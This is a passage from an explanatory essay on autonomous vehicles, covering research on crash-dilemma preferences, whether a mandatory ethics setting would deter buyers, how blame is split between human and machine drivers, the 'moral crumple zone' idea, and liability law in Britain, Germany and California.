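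Other laboratory work has mostly studied fatal dilemmas. The 34 participants in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* preferred to sacrifice passengers rather than pedestrians. They also found a car's decision more acceptable when it matched their own, so any common rule is likely to displease people who would have chosen differently. Experts also disagree. *All things equal* reports interviews with 46 specialists in automated vehicles, a few of whom favoured self-preservation. One thought that human drivers are selfish by nature and that cars should behave the same way.

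The newest research, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, September 2026), concerns ordinary driving. It varied a driver's character, whether the driver obeyed traffic rules and whether a collision followed. In one study, 457 professional ethicists read about the scenes or watched them on video. In another, members of the public judged immersive simulations. The driver's character had the strongest and most consistent effect. The format also changed how much each factor mattered, so answers to a written survey may not show how people would react to the same event on a street.

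The ethicists tended to agree about these everyday scenes even though they favoured different moral theories, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a common rule for routine driving. But observers can judge the motives of a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital, and software does not have motives in that sense.

### Whether a common rule would slow adoption

None of these studies measured what people buy, and no carmaker is known to sell a car with an ethics setting, so researchers cannot compare survey answers with sales. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) discusses how well hypothetical answers predict real choices and judgments. Where earlier research found large differences between the two, they were mostly in how people act and less in how they judge others. By that standard, the approval ratings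 are better evidence than the purchase intentions.

Takaguchi and colleagues are concerned that requiring every self-driving car to have the same setting could reduce adoption. At first, 74% of British and 82% of Japanese participants said they were likely to buy a self-driving car. When one setting was required, those figures fell to 47% and 60%, even with the most acceptable setting. About three-quarters of each group would have bought a car with at least one of the three settings. Takaguchi and colleagues therefore argue that letting buyers choose may save the most lives, at least while many people still drive themselves.

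The invented encounter can show how many lost buyers would cancel out the benefit of a rule. Suppose, as before, that human drivers impose a risk of 10 in a million on occupants and 20 in a million on pedestrians. Suppose also that self-driving cars all perform A if there is no rule and B if there is one. If a share s of all cars drive themselves, the total number of serious injuries per million encounters is

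without the rule: 30 − 23s

with the rule: 30 − 25s

The rule reduces injuries only if the share of self-driving cars with it is more than 23/25, or 92%, of the share without it, so it would have to deter fewer than 8% of buyers. For pedestrians alone, the formulas are 20 − 14s without the rule and 20 − 19s with it, so pedestrians would benefit unless the rule deterred more than about 26% of buyers.

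In Japan, where the compulsory setting put pedestrians first, the fall from 82% to 60% means that 27% of buyers dropped out. If real buyers did the same, total injuries would rise from about 11 to 15 per million encounters, while pedestrian injuries would hardly change.

Real buyers may well be less sensitive than the survey participants. Participants gave their first answer before they had read about cars that might let them die, so part of the drop may be a reaction to the subject. The settings in the survey were also much harsher than B. Someone who replaced an ordinary car with one that performs B would still reduce their own risk from 10 in a million to 4 in a million. Robotaxi passengers do not buy the car, so a fleet owner could follow the rule without persuading each passenger to choose it.

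People who want other cars to minimise harm may not choose such a car themselves, and this gap between approval and purchase is a fairly good argument for a common rule. The gap is weaker evidence that a rule would keep them in human-driven cars. Takaguchi and colleagues mention a compromise in which buyers choose their car's setting at first, and one setting becomes compulsory once self-driving cars have replaced most others. By then, millions of owners might object to losing the setting they had paid for.

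### Blame when a person and a machine both make a mistake

A car's occupant may also care about who will be blamed after a crash. Awad and colleagues ran five studies of hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver controlled the car, and the backup driver was supposed to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to swerve away. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

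If only the backup driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. The results differed when both drivers made mistakes. The table gives average ratings out of 100 from the first study, which had 786 participants. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reported these ratings.

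| Main driver | Backup driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine that failed alongside a person got 53 or 57 points, while one that made the same mistake alongside another machine got 68 or 69. The person got more than 70 points in either role.

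The size of this effect varied widely. In the first two studies, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. The difference fell to about 4 points when the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. It was 11 points when participants recruited from the same paid-task website read about a crash in a realistic news article, but only 3 when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same kind of article. People who answer surveys on such websites may be harder on human drivers than the general public is. The direction of the effect is well supported, but a difference of 3 points out of 100 may be too small to change a jury's decision.

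Awad and colleagues feared that juries would let carmakers off too lightly, leaving them with little reason to improve their designs. They pointed out that before the 1960s, courts tended to blame drivers for crashes, and carmakers did little to protect occupants until the law required it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, killed a pedestrian while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. As the experiments would predict, the jury assigned more of the responsibility to the driver (67%) than to Tesla (33%). But it did not let Tesla off lightly, ordering the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages on top of its share of the compensation. Tesla said it would appeal.

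In the experiments, when a backup machine wrongly overruled the driver and swerved into a pedestrian, participants gave the machine 84 points of blame and the driver 19. A carmaker might therefore leave out an emergency override that would prevent many crashes, because the company would take nearly all the blame for the few that the override caused.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people make allowances for how hard it is to take over. Each of the 250 participants read one of five stories in which a car drove itself well for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

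Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but did not blame them less for that reason. They blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to read or look for a podcast. On average, they rated the vehicle and its maker more than 50 points below the driver.

Some of this blame is reasonable. A driver who decides to read the news has neglected a duty, and that decision can make them responsible for a crash they could no longer prevent. But drivers don't decide to daydream, and participants blamed even attentive drivers only about 10 points less than distracted ones. Given how long takeovers usually take in experiments, people seem willing to blame drivers for not doing something that many drivers could not have done.

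When the difference in control is large, people assign blame partly according to who had control. The survey paper *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (November 2026) cites research in which people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the humans had less control. They still gave the humans some of the blame at high levels of automation.

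### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of the paper's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level and the managers had ignored earlier faults.

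Elish also discusses the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's automatic braking was switched off, and its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Video showed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down just before the impact. According to MIT Technology Review, early headlines blamed Uber, but the focus shifted within days.

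Uber settled with Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, and in March 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez could have braked, and the NTSB concluded in 2019 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. It named her distraction by a phone as the immediate cause. But it also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had created a job that people do badly and removed a safeguard against their lapses. The company paid compensation and lost its permission to test in Arizona, but the only person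 convicted of a crime was an employee who had no say in the car's design.

People do sometimes blame the machine, as in Elish's account of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to trace the fault to the software before the press covered it. A moral crumple zone seems more likely when a crash becomes public immediately and someone was visibly in a position to prevent it.

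### How the law divides responsibility

Under British, German and Californian law, the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for driving carefully, though an injured person may also sue the maker over a defect. The three sets of rules differ more once the software is legally doing the driving. In the table, the keeper is the person or company that runs a vehicle for its own purposes, often but not always the owner.

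| | United Kingdom | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, until the time allowed for a takeover runs out | May look away but must stay ready to take over; is liable unless they can show they were not at fault | Counts as the operator even while the system drives |
| Maker | Answers to the regulator if it is the company that obtained authorisation; the insurer can seek repayment from it for a defect | Is liable for defects | Is liable for defects and can receive police notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law |
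| Operator of a driverless service | Needs a licence and must oversee journeys | Is usually the keeper and must provide a technical supervisor | Is often the same company as the maker |
| Who usually pays an injured pedestrian first | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer, whoever was at fault | Whoever the pedestrian can prove is liable, or that party's insurer |

In Britain, responsibility follows control more closely in criminal law than in compensation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, people are not to blame for driving they did not do. These rules cover only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and a car can qualify only if its takeover requests allow enough time to respond. The authorisation scheme is planned for 2027, and until then drivers of private cars remain responsible. For compensation, a 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay the victim of a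 crash caused by an authorised car, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Germany separates compensation from control even more sharply. A keeper who was asleep at home must still compensate a pedestrian whom the car injures. The pedestrian does not have to prove whether a person or a program made the mistake, though the rule may seem unfair to the keeper. The car must also record when control passes between the driver and the system, which helps courts and insurers determine later which one made the mistake. The duties of a Level 3 driver are harder to defend. The driver may look away from the road but must take over, even without a request, if it becomes obvious that the system can no longer cope. Someone who is looking away could easily miss this.

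In California, the operator of a self-driving car is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on. This left police with no obvious person to ticket when a robotaxi broke a traffic rule. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the maker a notice of noncompliance. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the state's motor vehicle department can use it when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit.

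Victims in Germany will soon find it easier to hold makers responsible. A new EU directive on product liability covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove one. This should move more of the cost to the companies that control the design.

Liability also gives makers a reason to prefer some manoeuvres over others. A maker that paid the same amount for every injury would choose B, which has the lowest total risk. But compensation usually includes lost earnings, so injuring a surgeon tends to cost more than injuring a pensioner. A program that minimised only its maker's legal costs would therefore take more care around people who looked well paid. German and EU law forbid cars to rank people this way.
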